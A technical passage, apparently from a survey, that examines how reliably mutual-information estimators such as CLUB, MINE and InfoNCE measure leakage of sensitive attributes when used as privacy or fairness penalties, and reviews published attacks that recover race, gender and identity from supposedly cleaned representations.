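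The corollary's ε depends on q's log-likelihood, which can be measured on held-out data, and on E_P[log p(Z|S)], which is unknown. The developer can therefore see that one q fits better than another, but not how far the better one is from p(Z|S). When the likelihood stops rising, q may match p(Z|S) or may only be the best fit within the chosen family. In the ±1 and ±2 example, the Gaussian's likelihood settles at its maximum while the reading stays at 0.281.

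The fit also has to be extremely good. If Z has 100 independent Gaussian components and q overestimates each one's standard deviation by 1%, the divergence totals about 0.0098 nats. The corollary would then allow an estimate of zero when the true mutual information is as high as 0.0098 nats, which is enough for an attacker to guess sex correctly 57% of the time.

If q is a classifier, its cross-entropy does provide a limit on ε that a developer can compute, because H(S|Z) cannot be negative. This gives

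I(Z;S) ≤ vCLUB + cross-entropy

When the classifier is almost always right, the cross-entropy is small but vCLUB is large. When the penalty has reduced the classifier to chance-level predictions, vCLUB is zero and the cross-entropy is 0.693 nats. The limit on the mutual information is then 0.693 nats, which was known before training.

A developer can sometimes prove that vCLUB is not an upper bound by finding a valid lower bound that exceeds it. In the ±1 and ±2 example, a small classifier that uses the size of Z would give a lower bound close to 0.693 nats, well above vCLUB's 0.281. But if no critic gives a lower bound above vCLUB, vCLUB may still not be an upper bound. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* lists four tractable upper bounds on I(Z;S) from earlier work, and vCLUB is not among them.

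A vCLUB estimate may be close to the true mutual information even when q fits the conditional distribution poorly. Cheng and colleagues tested their estimator on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian vectors with up to 10 nats of true mutual information. At 10 nats, CLUB with the exact conditional distribution would be about 34 nats. Their learned version had the lowest bias of the methods they compared, including lower bounds that could hardly be wrong by more than 10 nats. Its estimate must therefore have been well below 34 nats, so q must have been far from the true distribution. Errors in q happened to offset the looseness of CLUB in that test, but the theory does not ensure that they will do so by the right amount elsewhere.

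### Training against a moving encoder

Training alternates between q and the encoder, as it does between MINE's critic and the encoder. Each round first updates q to raise the average of log q(zᵢ|sᵢ) over a batch of N pairs. For each i, it then subtracts the average of log q(zⱼ|sᵢ) over every j in the batch from log q(zᵢ|sᵢ). The mean of these differences is the CLUB estimate, and the round ends by updating the encoder to lower both this estimate and the task loss.

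Unlike an adversarial critic, q isn't trained to raise the quantity that the encoder lowers. It is trained only to fit the data.

Computing the CLUB estimate takes N² evaluations of q for a batch of N examples. A sampled version, vCLUB-S, picks one random j for each i, which reduces the number to about 2N. It has the same average but a higher variance. Both versions can pair an example with itself in the shuffled term, which multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N on average, a reduction of 1.6% for a batch of 64. An out-of-date q can cause much larger errors.

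Suppose men's representations follow a Gaussian with mean +1 and variance 1, women's follow one with mean −1 and variance 1, and q matches both exactly. The true mutual information is about 0.34 nats, and the CLUB estimate is 1. If q then stays fixed while the encoder moves the two means to +a and −a, the estimate equals a. It correctly reaches zero when the groups coincide, but its slope there is still 1, so the encoder can lower its loss further by moving the means past each other. At a = −1 the groups have swapped places and the true information is again about 0.34 nats, but the estimate is −1. Refitting q would return the estimate to +1 and push the means back toward each other. True mutual information is never negative, so an estimate well below zero is a sign that q is out of date, but a small positive estimate doesn't rule this out.

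Refitting q more often reduces this error but takes time. In *Scalable Infomin Learning*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared vCLUB with several other penalties, giving its q at least as much training time per step as their own method needed. They then trained separate networks to find any remaining dependence. On census records, the highest correlation these networks found between a function of Z and a function of race was 0.94 without a penalty and 0.26 with vCLUB. On images of three simple shapes, a classifier could still identify the shape from Z 48% of the time with vCLUB, compared with 33% for guessing. Two adversarial penalties did worse on the shapes, at 54% and 55%. They suggest that the upper bound was loose in the census test because q had too little time to train. A badly fitted q could equally have put the estimate below the true mutual information, making the penalty too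 weak to remove the remaining dependence.

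## How large the errors are: bias, variance and tests with known answers

In a batch of 64 examples, sampling noise alone is larger than a leak of 0.01 nats, which is enough for an attacker to guess a person's sex correctly 57% of the time. Bigger samples reduce the noise, but no finite sample can give an upper limit on I(Z;S) that holds for every distribution. Benchmarks with known answers mostly use values of about 0.2 nats or more, on data that stay fixed while the estimator runs.

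### Noise in a single batch

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, derive a minimum for this noise. Their result is simplest for the NWJ estimator (after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan), a close relative of MINE with no logarithm in its second term:

Î = E_P[T] − E_Q[exp(T − 1)]

This is also a lower bound on the mutual information, and it reaches the true value when T = log(P/Q) + 1. Suppose the critic is perfect in this sense. Then exp(T − 1) equals the density ratio r = P/Q, whose average over all shuffled pairs is exactly 1. The estimator has to approximate that average from n shuffled pairs, and the variance of r is

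Var_Q[r] = E_Q[r²] − 1 = E_P[r] − 1 ≥ exp(E_P[log r]) − 1 = exp(I) − 1

The second step holds because weighting Q by r gives P, and the inequality is Jensen's. Averaging over n pairs divides the variance by n, so

variance of Î ≥ (exp(I) − 1)/n

For large n, MINE with a perfect critic has the same minimum. With n = 64 the formula gives:

| True information in nats | Minimum variance | Minimum standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the true value |
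|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 0.693 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.028 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 0.00016 | 0.0125 | 125% |

The exponential growth in variance matters for disentanglement, where two codes can share several nats and the batch must grow in proportion to exp(I) to keep the variance steady. It hardly matters for a binary attribute that splits the data evenly, because r is then at most 2 and its variance at most 1. For such an attribute, the difficulty is at the bottom of the table, where a weak leak is lost in the noise because noise falls only with the square root of the information.

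The actual noise is larger than this minimum. For the faces whose features make one sex 57% likely, r is either 1.14 or 0.86, and its variance is 0.0196. The first term of the estimate, an average over real pairs, adds about the same amount of variance. With 64 real pairs and 64 independent shuffled pairs, the standard deviation is about 0.025 nats, two and a half times the leak. An adversarial classifier avoids the noise from shuffled pairs, but its estimate would still have a standard deviation of about 0.017 nats.

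This noise need not ruin training. For a fixed critic, NWJ's batch estimate is unbiased, so errors from different batches tend to cancel over many encoder updates. The noise does more harm when a developer treats a single estimate as evidence that the information is gone. Even with a perfect critic, reducing the standard deviation to 0.001 nats for these faces would take about 39,000 real pairs and as many shuffled ones.

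Song and Ermon's own remedy is SMILE, which clips the critic's output to between −τ and τ inside MINE's log term. In their Gaussian tests, its variance was up to nearly a hundred times lower than NWJ's, with similar bias. But clipping makes no difference when the leak is weak, because a perfect critic's outputs are already within the limits. For the 57% faces, those outputs are only 0.13 or −0.15, and the smallest τ they tried was 1.

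### Ceilings on large values

Contrastive estimators, of which InfoNCE (also called CPC) is the best known, have low variance but a hard ceiling. For each example in a batch of n, the critic f, which outputs positive numbers, compares the true partner with every candidate in the batch:

Î = average over i of log [ f(zᵢ,sᵢ) / ( (1/n) Σⱼ f(zᵢ,sⱼ) ) ]

The sum includes f(zᵢ,sᵢ) itself, so the fraction is at most n and the estimate is at most log n. For a batch of 64, that limit is 4.16 nats. If two codes shared 10 nats and the encoder cut that to 6, the estimate would barely change. An estimate of 10 nats would need a batch of at least 22,000, and the critic would have to score nearly 500 million pairs.

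McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that a similar limit applies to every method that guarantees a lower bound with high confidence. Suppose that, for every distribution, a method's estimate from N samples is below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. Then, if N is at least 50, the estimate is also below 2 ln N + 5 at least 96% of the time, for every distribution. With 10,000 samples, no such method can reliably give a lower bound above about 23 nats.

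Their proof for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, of which mutual information is a special case, starts with a method that is given P exactly but only N samples from Q. Replace Q with a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under P, so the divergence of P from the mixture is at most ln N. But at least a quarter of the time, all N samples from the mixture come from Q, and the method cannot distinguish them from samples of Q itself. A method that is safe for the mixture must therefore stay below ln N on most samples from Q, even if the true divergence is hundreds of nats. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) restates the limit for the usual case, where both distributions are known only through samples.

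This contradicts Belghazi and colleagues' theorem on the sample size sufficient for MINE. McAllester and Stratos trace the conflict to a misapplied inequality in the proof and conclude that the sample size must grow exponentially with the range of the critic's outputs. The worst-case figure of 2.8 billion samples for a small critic came from the uncorrected theorem, so it is more likely too low than too high.

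### Estimates that are too high

With a finite sample, MINE can also overestimate, for two reasons.

One source of bias is the logarithm in MINE's second term. The average of exp T over a sample is correct on average, but by Jensen's inequality its logarithm is too low on average. MINE subtracts that logarithm, so its estimate is too high on average. For the 57% faces and a batch of 64, this bias is only about 0.00015 nats, but it can be much larger when the mutual information is large. In the earlier system that transmits one of 256 symbols unaltered, the true value is 5.5 nats. A critic that outputs 5.5 for matching pairs and −10 for the rest gives almost exactly that value over the whole distribution. But 64 shuffled pairs have a 78% chance of containing no match, and the estimate is then 15.5 nats.

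The other reason is overfitting. A critic trained on a finite sample learns accidental patterns in it, which raise the estimate on that sample. A standard large-sample result is that fitting d useless weights to N examples raises the average log-likelihood on those examples by about d/(2N) nats. If a logistic regression critic with 100 inputs trains on 5,000 people whose representations are independent of their sex, its estimate will average about 0.01 nats on those people and −0.01 on new people. The estimate on the training data would therefore indicate a leak that does not exist, and the estimate on held-out data could miss a real leak of the same size.

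Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, observed both effects with larger critics. On data with 4 bits of true mutual information, the training estimate rose past the true value with no visible change in the curve, while the held-out estimate rose and then collapsed. They stop training when the held-out estimate peaks but report the training estimate from that point, arguing that the held-out estimate is too low on average.

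### Why no finite sample gives a general upper limit

A penalty requires an upper bound on the information. No method can guarantee one from samples alone, because the samples may miss fine structure in Z that reveals S completely.

The data could be produced in two ways. In the first, Z falls at random into one of K tiny cells and S is a separate coin toss, so I(Z;S) is zero. In the second, Z falls into the same cells, but a coin toss made beforehand for each cell sets S for every point in that cell. Z therefore determines S, and I(Z;S) is 0.693 nats.

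The two can be told apart only if the sample contains at least two people from the same cell, since a single person reveals nothing about whether a cell's members share a value. For N people, the chance of any such coincidence is at most N²/(2K). With a million people and 10¹⁵ cells, it is 0.05%. (Three 32-bit numbers have enough precision to separate far more cells than that.)

Suppose a method computes an upper limit from the sample that is correct at least 95% of the time for every distribution. On data of the second kind, the computed limit must be at least 0.693 nats in 95% of samples. Data of the first kind produce the same samples except in 0.05% of cases, so the limit must also be at least 0.693 nats there about 95% of the time, although the true value is zero. This is no better than the limit the developer knew before collecting data. A larger sample doesn't help, because for any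 N there is a K large enough to produce the same result. McAllester and Stratos count coincidences in the same way to prove their limit on estimates of entropy.

The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible predictor, or one minus the best attacker's accuracy. In *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) prove that no estimate of it has a guaranteed rate of convergence without further conditions on the distribution, even when the label has two values and the feature is a whole number. Without such conditions, a developer cannot work out in advance how many samples would bring an estimate of the best attacker's accuracy within one percentage point of the truth.

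These are worst cases, and ordinary training may never produce structure this intricate. An attacker who has only a sample of labelled representations could detect the cells no better than the estimator can, and could use the leak only by knowing or guessing the rule that defines them. Assumptions that exclude fine structure, such as a known amount of noise in Z, also make upper limits possible again. But those limits are guaranteed only if the assumption holds, and an estimate from samples cannot establish that.

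### Self-consistency tests

When the true value is unknown, an estimator can still be checked against properties that mutual information must have. Song and Ermon propose three tests:

- Independence: the estimate is zero when the two variables are independent.
- Data processing: computing something from a variable does not raise the estimate, and adding the result alongside the original leaves it unchanged.
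- Additivity: two independent copies of the same pair of variables give twice the estimate for one.

The tests used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). One variable was an image and the other was the same image with only its top rows visible. The tests compared InfoNCE, MINE, SMILE and a generative estimator, which models the distributions themselves with variational autoencoders.

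The three critic-based estimators passed the independence test and the generative one failed it. MINE did poorly on the data-processing test with the digits, possibly because of numerical instability, and the generative estimator did poorly on it with the photographs. The generative estimator was nearly perfect on the additivity test, while for the other three the ratio, which should be 2, fell towards 1 as more rows became visible. Song and Ermon conclude that optimising these estimates is not necessarily related to optimising mutual information, and that successes with them may have some other cause.

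Even if an estimator passed all three tests, that would be weak evidence that it can be trusted as a penalty. An estimator that always outputs zero passes them, since zero is correct for independent variables, does not rise when the data are processed, and equals twice itself. Song and Ermon describe the conditions as necessary but not sufficient. The tests can expose inconsistent estimates, but an estimator that consistently misses a leak can still pass.

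### The July 2026 benchmark

Tests with known answers can detect an estimator's errors. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) constructs such tests in two ways. The first takes synthetic variables whose mutual information has a formula and applies an invertible transformation to each, which changes the variables but not their mutual information. The second pairs real images so that they share a known amount of information, for example by choosing two digits whose labels are related to a controlled degree and then selecting a random image of each.

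The comparison covered MINE, NWJ, InfoNCE, two estimators based on distances between neighbouring data points (KSG and WKL), and MINDE, which uses diffusion models and has a conditional and a joint version. No estimator was best in every case. The neighbour-based methods performed best on low-dimensional data, and conditional MINDE did better when the mutual information was large.

The table gives errors in nats for pairs with related labels. The estimators worked on raw pixels for the digits and, for the photographs, on 16 features from a network already trained to process such images.

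| True value | MINE, pixels | NWJ, pixels | MINDE, pixels | MINE, features | NWJ, features | MINDE, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 2.3 | 0.40 | 1.36 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The second row shows that a low estimate from pixels would mean little, even though MINE and NWJ look accurate in the first. NWJ's error there is 0.41 on a true value of 0.5. Because NWJ is a lower bound, it most likely underestimates, giving about 0.09. MINDE overestimates when the true value is zero, giving 0.06 or 0.07 nats. A real leak of 0.06 nats could support up to 67% accuracy, so a developer could not tell whether an estimate of this size was an error or a substantial leak.

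The results on features are far better. With 512 features instead of 16, MINE's error was still no more than 0.05 nats, although MINDE was too unstable to give a result. Foresti and colleagues also report that MINE-type estimators failed completely on the uncompressed photographs, and they recommend compressing data before estimating. Penalties have an advantage here because they normally work on a representation that is already compressed.

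An estimator's accuracy depends as much on how the variables are expressed as on how many there are. Every estimator did much worse on the synthetic variables after a complicated invertible transformation, which is something an encoder can also apply. In one test, two 64-dimensional Gaussian vectors shared 128 nats, and conditional MINDE estimated about 100. When Foresti and colleagues rescaled each component to a uniform distribution, the true value stayed at 128 but the estimate fell to about 50.

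MINDE has another bias that could hide a leak. It compares data at many noise levels but never at zero noise, so it cannot distinguish the real data from a slightly blurred version. In the earlier example, one component of Z is +0.001 for men and −0.001 for women. If the smallest noise level has a standard deviation of 0.01, only about 0.005 of the 0.693 nats would remain.

### Subsampling checks

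Abdelaleem and colleagues offer a way to find out whether an estimate is trustworthy when the true value is unknown. Their protocol, which works with any neural estimator, runs as follows:

1. Estimate the mutual information from the full dataset, then from each half, each third and so on down to tenths.
2. Repeat with larger critics until the estimate stops rising.
3. Plot the estimate against the number of parts. If the points lie close to a straight line, extend it to zero parts, which corresponds to unlimited data, and report that value with an error bar.
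4. If the points curve, drop the smallest subsets and try again. If too few subset sizes remain, report that estimation failed.

On 500-dimensional data with 4 bits of mutual information, the protocol estimated 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 samples. Joint MINDE estimated 412 bits from 16,384 samples of the same data, and the conditional version estimated 131 bits.

The good result depended on all the dependence in those data coming from only 10 hidden variables. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 hidden variables, the estimate was far below the true value with 500 samples, and the estimator still recovered only part of the information with about 100,000. Weaker dependence takes even more samples to detect. By their formula for an idealised Gaussian model, detecting any dependence takes about 2,300 samples when 0.01 nats of information is spread over 10 dimensions, and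 about 240,000 when it is spread over 100.

A two-valued attribute trivially satisfies the condition, because one number, the probability p(s|z), contains all the information Z has about S. That number can still be very hard to compute from Z, as in the xor representation, so the condition helps only if the critic can find the low-dimensional structure.

The check can also miss the error from a critic that is too simple, because it tests only whether the estimate depends on the amount of data, and such a critic can give the same wrong answer at every sample size. One standard suite of 40 synthetic tasks includes a pair of three-dimensional variables twisted into a spiral, which share 1.02 nats. With a small critic, the protocol's estimate was 0.69 ± 0.04 and passed the straight-line test. A wider critic gave 0.99 ± 0.05. For the xor representation, logistic regression would give an estimate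 near zero on every subset, and so a straight line with a small error bar. The only protection is to try larger critics, and the developer has to decide when to stop enlarging them.

The error bars can mislead even with an adequate critic. On the 500-dimensional data, raising the sample from 256 to 16,384 changed the estimate to 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, three error bars below the true value. Abdelaleem and colleagues consider modest underestimation a minor concern and value their procedure for never greatly overestimating, because the main danger in scientific work is reporting a dependence that does not exist. With a privacy or fairness penalty, the main danger is missing a dependence that does exist. Abdelaleem and colleagues also acknowledge that no general-purpose estimator can capture information in features too fine for the sample to resolve.

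### Supervised and diffusion-based estimators

Newer estimators are more accurate, but their estimates are not guaranteed to be upper or lower bounds. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) train a network on 625,000 synthetic datasets with known answers to take a new dataset and output its mutual information directly. With 300 to 500 samples, over a range from 0 to 40 nats, its typical error was about 0.5 nats on families of distributions it had trained on and about 3 nats on new ones, compared with about 6.6 nats for KSG on the new ones. MIST roughly passed the independence test but failed the data processing and additivity tests. Gritsai and colleagues describe reliability during optimisation as an open challenge for estimators in general.

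*MMG* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to remove noise from one variable, with and without access to the other. Access to the second variable makes the task easier if the two are related. When both denoisers are optimal, half the difference between their squared errors, added up over all noise levels, equals the mutual information. The best version succeeded on 39 of the 40 tasks in the standard suite, compared with 35 for MINDE, and MMG passed the self-consistency tests. But Yu and colleagues state that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because it subtracts one learned error from another and either may be too large.

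### Where the tests stop

None of these tests closely examines estimates at the scale of hundredths of a nat. Song and Ermon's Gaussian comparison starts at 2 nats. Foresti and colleagues step from 0 to 1 nat in their synthetic tests, and from 0 to 0.5 in their most closely spaced image tests. The suite of 40 tasks includes the lowest nonzero value, about 0.18 nats. Abdelaleem and colleagues estimated that value correctly, but their error bar was 0.03 nats, three times the size of a leak that gives an attacker 57% accuracy. Yu and colleagues report their results for the suite to one decimal place, so rounding could hide an error of nearly 0.05 nats, and a leak of that size could let an attacker reach about 66% accuracy. Gritsai and colleagues average their errors over such a wide range of values that small errors barely affect the result.

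The tests also leave out the encoder, and in nearly all of them the data don't change in response to the estimate. The exception is an experiment by Gritsai and colleagues in which 2 of 32 features determine an outcome, and gradient ascent adjusts a weight on each feature to raise the estimated information. MIST identified the right features more accurately than MINE or KSG. But because the optimiser was raising the estimate, it would be misled mainly by features whose information the estimator overrates. A penalty lowers the estimate, which pushes the encoder towards representations whose information the estimator underrates.

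This omission affects even the best results. Foresti and colleagues' tests with related labels assume that the label is easy to recover from each image, and their most accurate estimates came from features that already made it easy. A penalty trains the encoder to make the label harder to recover, so we can't infer the error at the end of training from an error of 0.01 nats on those features.

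## What fresh attackers recover after training

Attacking a finished encoder tests the representation that training actually produced. The usual procedure is:

1. Train the encoder with the penalty and record how well the critic predicts S at the end.
2. Freeze the encoder and run labelled examples through it to collect pairs of Z and S.
3. Train a new classifier, the *fresh attacker*, on those pairs from random starting weights.
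4. Compare its accuracy on held-out pairs with the critic's.

The encoder never received a gradient from the fresh attacker, so it could not adapt to that attacker. Apart from sampling error, H(S) minus the attacker's held-out cross-entropy is a lower bound on I(Z;S), as it is for the critic, so a positive value shows a leak. If the attacker's estimate is 0.05 nats and the critic's is zero, the critic's estimation gap is at least 0.05 nats. The attacker can miss information too, so an estimate of zero doesn't rule out a leak.

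### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on tweets. Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word and outputs one vector at the end. A classifier used that vector to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. A critic behind a gradient reversal layer was trained to predict the author's race, gender or age group. The race labels were predictions based on dialect and location. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The critic and the attacker had the same architecture, with one hidden layer of 300 units, and used the same training and test tweets.

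On the sentiment task, the critic predicted race with 49.0% accuracy after 50 passes through the data, and the attacker reached 56.0%. With 10,000 test tweets, the sampling error is about half a point, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The critic's size doesn't explain it either, because the attacker was a network of the same shape. The critic could have had the attacker's weights, but its training didn't produce them.

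The table gives the attacker's accuracy in percent. The last column compares how far the attacker's and critic's accuracies were from 50%, since a critic that is right 49% of the time is as informative as one that is right 51%.

| Task | Attribute | Without penalty | With penalty | Attacker's lead over critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 5.0 |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 9.2 |
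| Mentions | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 8.0 |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 6.9 |

On the sentiment task, the penalty removed 59% of the attacker's advantage over guessing when predicting race, but only 16% when predicting gender.

Information leaked even from the tweets used in training, so the encoder and critic had not merely failed to generalise. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%, where accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%. On 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training, the attacker predicted race with 59.7% accuracy, higher than the original 56.0%.

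They then tried to strengthen the critic by enlarging its hidden layer to between 500 and 8,000 units. This didn't help with race on the sentiment task, where the attacker's accuracy stayed between 56.2% and 58.1%. For gender, 8,000 units lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, 500 units lowered it from 57.3% to 54.3%, but 5,000 raised it to 60.2%, slightly above the accuracy for an encoder with no penalty.

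Heavier penalties were just as erratic. Tripling the weight raised the attacker's accuracy on race to 60.2%, and at five times the weight the sentiment classifier never got past 50%. Using five critics at once gave the most consistent improvement, with attacker accuracy of 54.8% for race, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age, but with ten critics the model could not learn the main task. Restarting the critic from random weights at intervals brought no further improvement.

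These data were balanced, which made them easier for the penalty to handle than most real datasets. When most of the positive tweets came from one racial group and most of the negative ones from the other, the attacker reached 73.5% without the penalty and 60.6% with it. Larger critics made the leak worse, and the attacker reached 63.8% to 69.4%.

### Whether the leak extends to new people

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the gender and age experiments and interpreted them differently. They made sure no one's tweets appeared in both the training and test sets. Attackers still beat chance after the penalty, scoring 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age.

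But when Barrett and colleagues applied the same attackers to other collections of tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, accuracy mostly fell to between 48% and 53%. The one clear exception was age in blogs, at 55.1%. They conclude that the attackers had mostly learned correlations peculiar to one sample, which would not bias a model's decisions about new people.

Without the penalty, an attacker's accuracy at predicting age also fell, from 67.9% on the original dataset to about 50% to 51% on other data, so the drop is not evidence that the penalty worked. It does mean that accuracy a few points above chance on one dataset may be a poor guide to how a deployed model will treat other people.

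The objection is weaker for privacy. Barrett and colleagues did not retrain their attackers on the new collections, and an attacker with labelled examples from the new population could learn whatever correlations hold there. They also left out race, for which Elazar and Goldberg had found the largest leak, one that persisted on unseen tweets.

### Seven datasets and a better attack

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) studied models split between a user's device and a server, where the server sees only the representation. Their critic and attacker again had the same architecture. Except in the last column, the figures in the table are percent accuracies at predicting the sensitive attribute.

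| Data | Sensitive attribute | Guessing | Without penalty | With penalty | Task accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Age band | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 4.2 |
| UTKFace (faces) | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 0.2 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 0.9 |
| Places365 (scenes) | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 0.6 |
| Tweets | Author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | 18.3 |
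| Yelp reviews | Author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 1.0 |
| PIPA (photo albums) | Whether two faces come from one photo | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 25.3 |

The results vary widely. For scenes, the penalty removed 62% of the attacker's advantage over guessing and barely affected performance on the task. For photo albums it removed 92%, but the model lost a third of its accuracy at recognising people. For health records it removed 3%. The table doesn't include the training critic's accuracy, so it shows how much information still leaks but not how far off the critic was. Song and Shmatikov also tested the critic-free method of Moyer and colleagues, which hid identities and scene types much better than adversarial training did, but hid race no better.

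A heavier penalty did not reliably help here either. For the FaceScrub faces and the tweets, it hurt performance on the main task while the attacker's accuracy fell slightly or not at all. For UTKFace and Yelp, the attacker's accuracy went up. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the critic may have overpowered the rest of the training, making the penalty counterproductive.

They then built a stronger attack, which they call de-censoring. The attacker first trains a separate network to predict S from ordinary inputs, with no penalty, and keeps its internal features as targets. A second, small network learns to map each penalised representation to the first network's features for the same input. Finally, a classifier predicts S from the mapped features.

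The mapping cannot add information about S, by the data processing inequality, so any improvement means that the first attacker missed something already in Z. For race in UTKFace, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.4%, not far below the 62.2% without a penalty. It rose from 12.6% to 19.7% for scenes and from 30.2% to 40.4% for FaceScrub, where the new figure is higher than the plain attacker's accuracy on features with no penalty. (Song and Shmatikov give the FaceScrub gain as 12.24 points, although their two accuracies differ by 10.14.) The improvement was about half a point for health records and two to four points for tweets and reviews.

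A fresh attacker with the critic's architecture can miss much of the leak. Its accuracy also depends on choices unrelated to the encoder. Song and Shmatikov found far more leakage than an earlier study of adversarial training had reported. They point out that the earlier study attacked the finished features with logistic regression, a weaker model than the critic it had used in training.

### Six methods on motion-sensor data

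The largest differences between critic and attacker come from *PASS*, in which Chen and colleagues attacked six published methods that rely on adversarial training. The data were accelerometer and gyroscope recordings of 24 people during everyday activities. Each method alters a recording so that the activity stays recognisable but the person's gender and identity do not. The attacker runs labelled recordings through the trained method and trains a new classifier on the output.

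Results are given as *normalised accuracy gain*:

gain = (accuracy − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy on unaltered data − accuracy of guessing)

The table gives the gain in percent, with negative gains counted as zero. Guessing means always choosing the most common value, which is right 57.0% of the time for gender. A classifier on unaltered recordings is right 98.0% of the time.

| Method | Gender, training critic | Gender, fresh attacker | Identity, training critic | Identity, fresh attacker |
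|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV | 14.2 | 62.9 | 7.3 | 37.3 |
| GAP | 0.0 | 64.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |
| MSDA | 0.0 | 65.4 | 5.9 | 46.6 |
| BDQ | 18.2 | 56.0 | 5.8 | 30.8 |
| PPDAR | 0.2 | 65.7 | 0.9 | 49.8 |
| MaSS | 1.3 | 65.1 | 1.2 | 49.8 |

With GAP, for example, the training critic identified gender correctly 57.0% of the time, no better than guessing, while the fresh attacker did so 83.3% of the time. By Fano's inequality, the altered recordings still carried at least 0.23 nats of information about gender, out of a possible 0.68. That is about thirty times the minimum implied by 56% accuracy on tweets. Chen and colleagues describe their attacker only as a medium-sized network, so some of its advantage over the critic may come from a better architecture, but a developer who relied on the critic would have been misled either way.

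The six methods had still removed between a third and a half of the gain for gender, and at least half for identity. They did worse on other data. On recordings of spoken digits, attackers facing five of the methods recovered 69% to 89% of the gain for the speaker's gender. The sixth, GAP, held them to 13%, but it also destroyed most of the information about which digit the speaker said. On photographs of faces, attackers recovered 83% to 99.9% of the gain for sex, and several methods had hidden almost nothing.

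Chen and colleagues also gave the attacker twice as much motion data as the developer, which is plausible if the attacker is a large company. Gains for gender then ranged from 64% to 70%.

### Replacing the record instead of altering it

PASS itself, the alternative that Chen and colleagues propose, has no critic. It replaces each recording with another one, drawn at random from a fixed set of 4,096 training examples. A network turns the original x into a vector f(x), and each possible substitute x′ has a learned vector g(x′). The probability of choosing x′ is proportional to

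exp( cos(f(x), g(x′)) / 0.01 )

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The small divisor concentrates the choice on the substitutes whose vectors point most nearly the same way.

Because the output X′ can take only K = 4,096 values, its entropy is at most log K, or 8.32 nats. Therefore

I(X′;S) = H(X′) − H(X′|S) ≤ log K − H(X′|S)

Training lowers this limit by raising H(X′|S), which spreads the substitutes for each gender over the whole set. If every substitute were equally likely for women and equally likely for men, the limit would be zero. The network outputs the substitution probabilities directly, so H(X′|S) can be computed from a batch without a second network. Because a batch contains only some of the recordings, the computed H(X′|S) is too low on average and the limit too high, which is the safe direction for a penalty. However, the limit describes the training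 data and may not hold for recordings of new people.

Two more terms in the loss keep the output from becoming pure noise. One rewards substitutes that show the same activity as the original, and the other rewards a narrow range of substitutes for each recording, which preserves other features.

Under the attack that had broken the six other methods, the gain was 0.0% for both gender and identity on the motion data, while a classifier still achieved 98.1% of the possible gain in recognising the activity. The gains for gender and identity stayed at zero when the attacker had twice the developer's data. For the spoken digits, the gain was zero for gender and 96.5% for the digit. For faces, the gain for gender was 4.9%: the attacker was right 61.3% of the time, compared with 59.4% for guessing.

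A gain of zero does not rule out a leak, and it is especially weak evidence for the voices, because 80% of the recordings are of men. Suppose that half of the outputs could only have come from men and the other half came from men 60% of the time. The best guess would always be "man", with 80% accuracy and a gain of exactly zero, but the outputs would carry 0.16 nats about gender. Measuring cross-entropy would reveal this leak. The training critics' zeros in the table have the same weakness.

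PASS also leaks when the attribute to hide is correlated with one to be preserved. Chen and colleagues used PASS to hide both sex and smiling in photographs while preserving features such as an open mouth and high cheekbones. Attackers then recovered 46% of the gain for smiling. They recovered 77% in a harder combination, where high cheekbones were the only feature to preserve. The output is also a picture of somebody else, so the method can't be used where the details of the original matter.

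### Speakers the critic never heard

*Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR* (Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues, 2019) studied speech recognition in which an encoder on the user's device sends features to a server that works out the words. The critic was trained to identify which of 251 known speakers was talking, and a gradient reversal layer trained the encoder to prevent it.

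With the penalty, the critic's accuracy at identifying speakers fell from 46.3% to 2.5%, even after Srivastava and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the critic for five more passes. The share of words transcribed wrongly rose only from 10.9% to 12.5%.

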